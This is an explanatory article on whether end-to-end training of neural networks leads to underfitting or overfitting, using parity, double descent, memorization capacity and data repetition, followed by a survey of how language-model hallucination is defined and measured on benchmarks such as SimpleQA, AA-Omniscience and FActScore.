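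The result is weaker evidence against end-to-end training than the stacked modules are. The two modules learn at the same time, but the world model learns from its own prediction errors, not from the gradient of a single output loss. There is also a simpler explanation for the failure: a robot that only turns never collects data about the route to the goal, so its world model never learns that there is something to gain. This is the familiar exploration problem in reinforcement learning, and better exploration might solve it without separating the modules.

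### Parity and the missing signal

The theoretical case is stronger. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah trained networks on parity. The input is a string of d random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of positions is odd or even. The networks had one hidden layer with 10d units, more than enough to represent any such rule. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as the strings grew longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing.

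Parity is hard to learn because a nearly correct guess about which bits matter scores no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3, and a network has found only bits 1 and 2. The parity of those two bits matches the label when bit 3 is 0 and differs from it when bit 3 is 1, so the network is right exactly half the time. In general, the parities of any two different subsets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs.

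Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved a bound on how much the gradient, averaged over all inputs, changes when the hidden subset changes. If the slopes of the network's output have a typical size of at most G, the variance of the gradient across the 2ᵈ possible subsets is at most G²/2ᵈ. For 30 bits, the gradients for different subsets typically differ by no more than about G/33,000. Training estimates the gradient from n examples, with random errors of roughly G/√n. By this calculation, a single step would need about a billion examples before the hidden subset had a noticeable effect on it.

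Such a gradient can be large, but it is uninformative because it is almost the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. If a gradient is only small, it can still point in the right direction, and a larger learning rate for the affected layers may then be enough. A larger learning rate doesn't fix an uninformative gradient. If the useful part has size 0.001 and the random part has size 1, multiplying the gradient by 1,000 gives 1 and 1,000, so the random part is still 1,000 times larger. Depth isn't the cause, because the parity network had only one hidden layer. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* treats vanishing gradients as a separate problem, which a different update rule solved in a simple case with completely flat activation functions.

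### One loss or two

The same paper also compares end-to-end training with decomposed training. Each example has k images, each showing one straight line that slopes up or down, and the label is the parity of the k slopes. One network gives each image a score, and a second network combines the scores into an answer. End-to-end training used only the loss on the final answer. Decomposed training added a loss on whether the first network had judged each slope correctly.

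The decomposed version quickly found a good solution for every k tested. End-to-end training worked for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even though it ran for 20,000 steps, compared with 2,500 for the decomposed version.

To find out why, the researchers measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient in the last layer of the image network at the start of training. The signal is the squared length of the average gradient that the correct labels produce, and the noise is how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. With end-to-end training on three or more images, the ratio was so low that sampling noise and the computer's rounding errors could hide the signal. A proof for an idealized version of the task shows that the signal shrinks exponentially as k grows.

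This is the best direct evidence that end-to-end training can cause underfitting. But the decomposed version had extra information, because someone had to label each line. That version still used gradients, so the experiment mainly shows that a loss on intermediate results can help a great deal. It doesn't show that blocking the gradient between the two networks would help.

### How far the criticism carries over to real networks

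Glasmachers's experiment shows that a chain of modules can be very hard to train if each must transform its input and none can be bypassed. The obvious objection is that designers have long avoided modules like his, which combine sigmoid bottlenecks with softmax outputs and have no residual connections. But adding residual connections would not make the test fair, because a shortcut around each module would carry the symbol to the output and solve the task with almost no learning.

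Both papers also use tasks designed to be hard. Glasmachers says he knows of no general way to train modules separately, and that layer-by-layer training usually does worse than end-to-end training. Separate training worked for the stacked modules because he knew each one should output the symbol it received, but nobody knows what the thirtieth layer of a language model should output.

Glasmachers left open whether the limits would appear in networks built for real tasks. So far, they have mostly not stopped end-to-end training from scaling. Developers have since used it to train language models with hundreds of layers and others with more than a trillion weights. Cutting the gradient between the blocks of a language model has so far raised its loss. End-to-end training has succeeded partly because designers keep the architectures it can handle and drop the others, but its success is still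 strong evidence that it does not generally fail as networks grow.

### Hard cases that still stand

Parity remains hard to learn, although the original theorem had gaps. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the theorem did not strictly prove that gradient descent on samples must fail, and suggests that gradient descent could succeed with carefully chosen starting weights. The theorem also applies to a subset of bits picked at random, so it does not explain why networks have difficulty learning parity even for one particular subset, such as all the bits.

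Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, filled that gap for a standard case. They studied networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and ordinary random starting weights, trained by gradient descent with a little noise added to each step. For any fixed subset above a certain size, the number of steps needed to make real progress grows exponentially with the number of bits in the subset. Yet a network can represent the subset's parity exactly with one more hidden unit than the subset has bits.

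Other algorithms solve the problem easily. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving systems of linear equations, finds the subset from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Researchers have also designed unusual networks that carry out this algorithm when trained by gradient descent. The difficulty therefore comes from training ordinary networks with averaged gradients.

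Small subsets are much easier. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, used ordinary gradient descent to find subsets of two to four bits among up to 30 within 100,000 steps, though not in every run. The error usually barely changed for most of the training, then suddenly dropped. The weights had been improving all along, so a developer who stopped before the drop would have wrongly concluded that the network could not learn the task. Barak and colleagues also give an example in which training the layers together works but training them one after another cannot, so local learning does not solve parity in general.

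Furman and colleagues examined where the difficulty comes from in tree tensor networks, simplified models that can represent parity. They proved that, for any target the model can represent, every local minimum is also a global one if the weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. The optimizer can still get stuck near saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss can fall in some directions. For parity with n bits, the loss near one such point falls only as the distance from it raised to a power of at least n/2. With 30 bits, moving 0.1 away would lower the loss by something like 0.1¹⁵. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* instead attributes the difficulty to uninformative gradients. Both explanations may be right, because the saddle point lies near a half-learned solution, which a network starting from random weights may never reach.

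Few practical tasks resemble parity over many random bits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about related results from cryptography. These results show that some networks can encode extremely hard problems, but they do not show that networks are unable to learn from the data people use in practice.

Multiplication is a more familiar hard case. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer Transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It got only about 1% of answers completely right, even on the training data, so it was clearly underfitting. It learned the first and last digits but not the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits and on carries. A 12-layer model did no better. When Bai and colleagues added a loss that made the two-layer model predict the running sum at each digit, accuracy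 rose to 99%. The gradient still ran through the network, as in the task with the sloping lines.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the conclusion that Transformers trained in the standard way struggle to learn long-range dependencies, and attributes the difficulty to the way the task is laid out. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only two digits and a carry. A model with 321 weights using such local steps learned the rules perfectly and applied them to numbers 683 times longer than those it trained on.

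Training on intermediate steps also makes parity tractable. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a simplified one-layer Transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if the loss includes the parities of smaller groups of bits and the model is given the correct earlier steps during training.

For language models, such steps can come from the text itself. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on strings of 50 bits followed by their parity. A quarter of the examples also included the running parity after each bit. After about ten million examples, the model's most likely answer was still no better than chance. But when the researchers sampled the model's answers at random, about a quarter of the answers included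 the steps, and those were correct.

The second stage, also end-to-end, used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, which made the model spell out the steps more often. Accuracy rose to 100% after comparatively few further examples. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the model had needed too many examples to learn the short answers directly, and that its size was not the problem.

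## Does end-to-end training make networks overfit?

Statisticians knew about overfitting long before deep learning, and four measurements are enough to show it.

### A curve through four points

Suppose the true relationship is y = x, but the measurements contain random errors. At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the measured values are 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 3. The straight line that fits best is y = 0.15 + 0.9x. It misses all four points slightly, but at x = 4 it predicts 3.75, close to the true value of 4. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all four points exactly, with zero training error, but at x = 4 it predicts 9.

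If someone repeated the measurements many times, with new errors each time, the predictions at x = 4 would vary. The bias is the difference between their average and the truth, and the variance measures how widely they scatter. The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance. For measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the numbers at x = 4 are:

| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error |
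|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 6.25 | 0.06 | 6.31 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0 | 17.25 | 17.25 |

The constant underfits because it cannot follow the trend, while the cubic overfits because it follows every measurement error. The differences are so large partly because x = 4 lies outside the measured range, but they follow the classical U-shaped pattern, in which error on new data first falls and then rises as a model becomes more flexible. Solving four equations gives the cubic, without layers or backpropagation, so overfitting does not require end-to-end training.

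The general theory uses capacity instead of a count of adjustable numbers. Capacity measures how flexibly a class of models can fit any possible data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the theory's main theorem. If a class has finite capacity and there are enough examples, the training error of every model in the class is probably close to its error on new data. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower. Capacity often grows with the number of weights, but it isn't the same thing. The curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number, α, but infinite capacity, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can match any labels on suitably placed points.

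### More weights than labels

Löwe and colleagues base the overfitting claim on networks that have more weights than labels. Their experiment helps separate the effect of labels from that of end-to-end training. They used STL-10, a collection of photographs with 5,000 labeled training images and 100,000 unlabeled ones. They trained a network with labels and without them, in each case both end to end and in separate blocks. For the versions without labels, they trained a simple classifier on the network's output.

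| Accuracy on new images | End to end | Separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained without labels | 80.5% | 81.9% |

Training without labels improved accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points. Splitting the network into blocks raised accuracy by about one point when it was trained without labels, which is within the variation between runs, and lowered it by six points when it was trained with labels. Löwe and colleagues think the supervised network probably did badly because it overfitted the small labeled set. If so, the cause was the scarcity of labels rather than end-to-end training, since the end-to-end network that learned from the unlabeled images did almost as well as the best version.

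Separate training can even increase overfitting. When Löwe and colleagues finished training each block before starting the next, the later blocks showed a larger gap between training and validation loss, and accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.8%. They tentatively suggest that blocks learning at the same time receive noisy inputs from one another at first, which makes it harder to fit accidental details of the training data.

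### Networks that can memorize noise

The number of weights in a network is also a poor predictor of overfitting. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) assigned random labels to the training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The networks could then only memorize which label went with which image. They still fitted the training set almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than with real labels, but they did no better than guessing on new images.

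The same networks made useful predictions when trained on the real labels. The table shows results for training without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) or weight decay (shrinking the weights towards zero during training).

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 100% | 85.8% |
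| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 100% | 52.4% |

All three networks had about 30 weights per training image, were trained end to end, and fitted the real labels perfectly, but their test accuracy ranged from 52% to 86%. Much of the difference must come from the architecture. Convolutional layers detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which suits photographs.

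Weight decay and random cropping raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such deliberate measures against overfitting, called regularization, can help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions.

These results are a problem for the classical explanation. Training can reach enough of what the network could represent to fit random labels, so the network's effective capacity is not low. The classical theorems remain true, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, but they guarantee little about a network that can fit anything. Zhang and colleagues proved that even a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each, which is about 103,000 weights for CIFAR-10.

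### When larger models overfit less

Enlarging a model beyond the size at which it fits all its training data can lower its test error, although the U-shaped curve suggests stopping before that size. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They trained a simple two-layer network, whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As they added units, the test error followed the U, falling and then rising, until the network had about 10,000 units, just enough to fit every training image. At that size, its answers on test images were useless. With still more units, the error fell again and ended below the bottom of the U.

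This pattern is called double descent. Belkin and colleagues also found it in two-layer networks with all their weights trained by backpropagation, and in random forests, which average many decision trees and don't use backpropagation. When they trained two-layer networks of different sizes on 4,000 digits in ten classes, the error peaked near 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units.

One proposed explanation is that a model with barely enough weights to fit the data can do so in very few ways, so its curve has to bend sharply to reach every point. A larger model can fit the same points in many ways, some of them much smoother. In an example with ten data points, a model with 40 random features needed large weights and produced a jagged curve. With 4,000 features, the overall size of the weights (adjusted for their number) fell from 695 to 159, and the curve was smoother. Similarly, in Windows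 on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a polynomial of degree 1,000 fitted by gradient descent passes through every training point and still stays close to the true curve.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern deep networks. They also found it over the course of training, where test error could fall, rise and fall again. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, test error peaks where a network can barely fit its training set, and more data can sometimes make results worse. A larger training set takes more weights to fit, so a network that was past the peak may end up at it.

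The double descent peak is easiest to see under special conditions. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) shows it for networks trained for up to 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. Developers normally stop training much earlier or use regularization. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that these practices may explain why double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Double descent also occurs outside deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in a linear model and traces it to work three decades before Belkin's.

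Belkin and colleagues thought that the classical U-shaped test-error curve might still apply to ImageNet, since fitting its million photographs in 1,000 classes could require about a billion weights. That estimate looks too high, at least for classification, because Zhang and colleagues reached 95% training accuracy on random ImageNet labels with Inception V3, which has only about 25 million weights.

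### Why gradient descent may pick a good solution

If many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, the training method determines which one the network ends up with. Gradient descent seems to favor some solutions over others even without explicit regularization, an effect known as implicit regularization.

For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5. The weights (1, 2) fit it exactly, but so do (5, 0) and (−15, 10). Each weight's slope is proportional to its input, so every training step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. If both weights start at 0, training therefore ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest w₁² + w₂². Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest weights in linear models generally.

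The result depends on the starting weights and the units of measurement. From (4, −2), the same training ends at (5, 0). If the weights start at 0 but the first input is recorded as 10 instead of 1, that input contributes 4.8 of the predicted 5, up from 1. The two models that start at 0 each have the smallest possible weights in their own units, but they make different predictions for new examples.

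Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap in the explanation. The classical theorems concern whole classes of models, and they know of no comparable theorem showing that a single smooth or simple model must predict well. The explanation therefore relies on the assumption that the data suit gradient descent's bias toward such models. That may often be true, perhaps because people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. In the random-label experiment, gradient descent presumably had the same bias, but it did not help the network predict new data.

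Zhang and colleagues add that implicit regularization does not explain why some architectures generalize better than others. Implicit regularization also doesn't settle the dispute over end-to-end training, because local learning usually relies on gradient descent too.

### Training networks together or apart

The strongest evidence for the charge comes from ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions are combined. Webb and colleagues averaged the networks' raw scores before turning them into probabilities, and used the following loss:

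loss = λ × (loss of the combined prediction) + (1 − λ) × (average loss of the individual networks)

The networks learn independently at λ = 0. At λ = 1, the only loss is on the combined prediction, so they train end to end like one large network.

Joint training helped when the networks were very small. Webb and colleagues trained an ensemble of 256 networks, each with four hidden units, to classify pictures of clothing. When the networks were trained independently, the ensemble misclassified 16.3% of the test images. Joint training with λ = 0.95 reduced this to 10.3%, almost matching the 10.2% of a single large network with the same number of weights. Full end-to-end training gave a similar error rate.

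Larger networks gave the opposite result. The next table shows test errors on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes.

| λ | 16 small networks | 8 medium networks | 4 large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25.0% | 19.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| 1 (end to end) | 29.6% | 25.7% | 22.1% |

End-to-end training was the worst of the four settings in every column. Webb and colleagues found that one network came to dominate the group, usually the one that was ahead after three passes through the data. Once that network fits an example well, the combined loss is low and the other networks receive little gradient. The other networks did poorly on both the training and test data, so this part of the failure is closer to underfitting.

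*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) also found overfitting. On CIFAR images, the gap between training and test loss grew much larger with joint training. On ImageNet, joint training gave lower accuracy for all eight kinds of network tested. For example, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly.

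Jeffares and colleagues blame learner collusion, in which jointly trained networks make errors that cancel when their predictions are averaged. If the correct value is 10, two networks that predict 4 and 16 have a perfect average, so the joint loss is zero even though both are far off. Their errors may not cancel on new data. To test for collusion, the researchers removed each network's constant tendency to predict too high or too low in four regression tasks. This eliminated about half of the disagreement among jointly trained networks. Leaving out some of the networks also hurt performance much more after joint training than after separate training, which suggests that the jointly trained networks depended on one another's errors.

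These experiments show that a joint loss can increase overfitting even when the networks and data stay the same. But the independent networks were also trained end to end, each on its own loss. The result therefore supports giving each complete network in an ensemble its own loss. It doesn't carry over easily to the layers within one network, because a middle layer normally can't produce a full answer the way an ensemble member can.

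### How much a language model can memorize

Large language models have far more training tokens than weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. Löwe's argument about scarce labels hardly applies to such a model.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities and carried 11 bits of information, so a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. A model that has memorized a sequence assigns it a high probability, which lets a compression program store the sequence in fewer bits. The number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorized.

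As the dataset grew, the total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each weight increased the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could store 450 megabytes, enough for about 5 million of the random sequences. This is an extrapolation, because the models in the capacity experiment had at most 20 million weights.

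Other methods give lower numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li made using invented facts. At that rate, a billion weights would hold 250 megabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per weight in another family of small Transformers, or roughly 100 megabytes for a billion weights.

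Even by the highest of these estimates, the 8-billion-weight model can store only about 0.002 bits per training token, so it can't have memorized most of its training text. It may have memorized some passages, especially ones that occur many times.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then relied more on general patterns. Test loss showed double descent as the amount of data passed the model's capacity. When the training set was large and had no duplicates, the models could complete passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen.

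### What happens when text runs short

Overfitting returns when developers train on the same text repeatedly. Such repetition is likely to become more common. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. Overfitting is also a risk in post-training, which often uses small datasets. Separately, fine-tuning on new facts can increase hallucination.

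A few repetitions do little harm. *q0* (2026) cites a finding by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for up to about four passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, studied what happens beyond that, in hundreds of models with up to a billion weights and up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their formula is:

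loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

N is the number of weights, D the total number of tokens processed, U the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the next two terms are the loss added by having too few weights and too little training. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, which is zero when the model reads each text only once. With as many weights as unique tokens, four extra passes add 4P to the loss. Doubling the number of weights raises that to 8P, while doubling the number of unique tokens instead lowers it to 2P. A more detailed version of the formula fits better, and its penalty grows faster than linearly with the number of repetitions.

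In practice, the formula led to better choices of model size and training length. For 250 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing, an older formula that doesn't account for overfitting gave a model with 280 million weights and 12 passes over the data, which reached a perplexity of 25.3. The new formula gave 700 million weights and 5 passes, which lowered the perplexity to 22.9.

Regularization matters much more here than it did for Zhang's image networks. Lovelace and colleagues increased weight decay to ten times its usual strength, which reduced the penalty P by about 70%. This made models worse when they were trained on each text only once. But with 250 million unique tokens and the largest computing budget tested for that amount of data, strong weight decay lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

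Kim and colleagues found much the same when training on 200 million tokens. With ordinary weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. With weight decay about 30 times stronger, the larger model did better, and they estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 as models grew without limit.

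An ensemble of three independently trained models with 300 million weights each did better than that estimated limit. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding more such models would approach a limit of 3.34, or 3.27 if each model trains longer with less weight decay. These changes make the individual models overfit more, but averaging their predictions more than makes up for it. A single model of the same size, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the improvement, so most of the gain doesn't require running many models after training.

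## What counts as a hallucination, and how is it measured?

Training and test error are enough to define underfitting and overfitting, but hallucination has no measure that everyone accepts. Researchers have published hallucination rates from about 1% to 97% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family alone. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted and what they divided it by. A difference in rates is therefore poor evidence about end-to-end training unless the definition and the test stay the same.

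### Unfaithful or untrue

Researchers who study summaries distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source doesn't contain. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize his 2018 paper about poetry workshops on environmental change. The summary gave the year as 2019 and reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. If Claude had the text of the paper, the wrong year is an intrinsic hallucination. The memory result is extrinsic, because the study didn't look at memory.

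Both types concern faithfulness to a source, which is different from truth. Suppose a model summarizes an old medical guideline.

| Sentence in the summary | In the guideline? | True today? |
|---|---|---|
| A dose that is still correct | Yes | Yes |
| A dose that doctors have since abandoned | Yes | No |
| A correct fact about the drug from elsewhere | No | Yes |
| An invented side effect | No | No |

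A test of faithfulness accepts the abandoned dose and counts the correct fact from elsewhere as a hallucination, while a test of truth does the reverse. In practice, the two tests can give very different results. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received a single outdated document along with a question. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 medical questions correctly without a document, but with the outdated one it gave answers to 74 of them that were faithful to the document and false.

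Castro Ferreira and colleagues measured faithfulness when they compared end-to-end systems with pipelines, so some of the additions they counted may have been true.

A third definition, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by Adam Kalai and colleagues, is that hallucinations are plausible falsehoods, with no reference to sources. The formal version divides plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and a model's error rate is the total probability it assigns to the errors. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person born on 12 May. "3 July" is a plausible error, "31 February" isn't plausible, and "I don't know" is valid. This definition suits mathematical analysis, and the paper uses it to prove that some error is hard to avoid.

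*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination more narrowly, as an output that neither the documents in the prompt nor the knowledge stored in the model's weights supports. This definition excludes faulty reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and errors that come from outdated or biased training data. A model that repeats a popular myth it has read thousands of times produces a plausible falsehood, but it doesn't hallucinate in this sense. Outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained, so they can't directly check whether an output meets the definition.

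Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use a broader definition that includes logically inconsistent output if it could change a clinical decision. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the hallucinations that remained in the study's tests to faulty reasoning about causes or timing. Most of these would probably not count under the narrower definition.

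### "Confabulation" and "bullshit"

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. A language model that invents a court case hasn't misperceived anything, so some researchers prefer "confabulation". Neurologists use this word when patients with memory disorders fill the gaps with invented events, without meaning to deceive anyone. Confabulation is closer to what a language model does because it involves producing false statements. Kim, Jeong and colleagues use the two words as synonyms.

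*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) gives "confabulation" a more useful technical meaning. The term covers only wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is not confabulating. The word fits less well when the right answer was in the prompt, since the model was not missing that information.

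In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for replacing the term "hallucination" with "bullshit". They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone indifferent to the truth, unlike a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it. They argue that developers build language models to produce text that looks human, and that the models produce true and false sentences in the same way. "Hallucination" suggests that something goes wrong only when the output is false, whereas "bullshit" also covers true outputs and so discourages users from treating false ones as rare malfunctions.

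This describes a base model well, since it learns to continue text whether or not the text is true. The description is less convincing for a model whose developers have rewarded correct answers and penalized wrong ones. Some recent models decline nearly all the questions they would otherwise get wrong, and it is odd to call that indifference to truth. "Hallucination" remains the standard word, partly because it doesn't imply that a model has or lacks intentions.

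### One set of answers, three rates

Even with an agreed definition, the hallucination rate depends on the denominator. Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Model B gets 60 right and 40 wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong answers, out of attempted questions | 16.7% | 40% |
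| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 20% | 100% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 40 | 20 |

Model B wins on accuracy, because that score doesn't penalize guessing, and loses on everything else.

Each rate has a different use. Dividing by all questions shows how often a user will get a false answer. Dividing by attempts shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly shows how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

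That last rate can mislead because it doesn't measure how many questions a model answers correctly. A model that declines every question scores a perfect 0%. The rate can also rise when a model answers more questions correctly. If model A learned the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it would have 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 abstentions. The number of wrong answers would be unchanged, but the rate would rise from 20% to 50%.

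### Short questions with a single answer

The simplest tests use questions with one factual answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, has about 4,300 of them, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The model answers in its own words, and a second language model compares that answer with the stored one and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The stored answers need checking too. In 2025 Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, which contains 1,000 questions from the original SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and dealt with questions whose sources disagreed. The main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. Model A would score 62.5 and model B 60, so this score rewards abstention slightly, but much less than subtracting wrong answers does.

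Tests like SimpleQA are meant for models answering from memory, and models with web search nearly solve them. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking on SimpleQA with search, and an estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. A score much above 95.1% would partly measure agreement with mistakes in the answer key.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers more heavily. It has 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in six fields. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions leave it unchanged, so zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct.

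Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The company keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, the average net score differed by 0.2 points between public and private questions, so training on the public ones doesn't seem to have raised scores much.

Two leading models resemble models A and B.

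| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68 and a net score of 46, so 22% of its responses were wrong. These made up about 69% of the 32% of responses that were not fully correct. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model but gave nearly five times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported Carbon's lead on October 28, when Google had released Carbon only to selected users.

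The lowest hallucination rate in the v1.1 results is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. In an older set of results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. Its name suggests a very small model, with about a billion weights. Such a model can't know much, so it must have declined almost every question it couldn't answer.

News reports often omit what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) presents that figure as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions. Artificial Analysis gives 11% for Carbon, so the article may have confused Carbon with Argon. In either case, the official rate is not a share of all questions.

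### Long answers, one claim at a time

A biography can contain thirty facts, so marking the whole text right or wrong would hide most of the information. FActScore, introduced by Sewon Min and colleagues in 2023, splits the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each make one claim. For example, "She was born in Lyon in 1950 and became a chemist" becomes three statements, about her birthplace, birth year and profession. A checker then looks for support for each statement in Wikipedia, and the score is the share of statements that are supported. ChatGPT scored only 58% on biographies in 2023.

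The method has two weaknesses. It counts a true fact against the model if Wikipedia doesn't mention it, and it can give a high score to a biography that mixes up two chemists with the same name, because each fact is true of one of them.

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), from 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. For each claim, a language model writes up to five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then decides whether the results support the claim. To keep a model from scoring well by writing very little, the final score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims relative to a target. If the target is 64, an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores about 0.43, while one with two out of two scores about 0.06.

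Recent models make few errors on tests of this kind. In results OpenAI published in 2025, five reasoning models that could browse the web got between 0.6% and 5.7% of their claims wrong on FActScore and on two sets of questions from LongFact, the test that SAFE was built for. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family's error rate on LongFact is as low as around 1% even without browsing, because the test's topics are well documented online.

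### Faithfulness to a document

In other tests, the model must answer using only a supplied document. Google's FACTS Grounding, from 2024, uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Judge models first reject responses that don't properly address the request, since a model could otherwise avoid errors by saying almost nothing. They then check whether the document supports everything in the response. The original version averaged the verdicts of three judges from different companies, because a language model may favour text like its own.

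Google has since added tests of memory and web search to the collection. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's own model ranked first, though a private set of questions and outside data sources make bias less likely.

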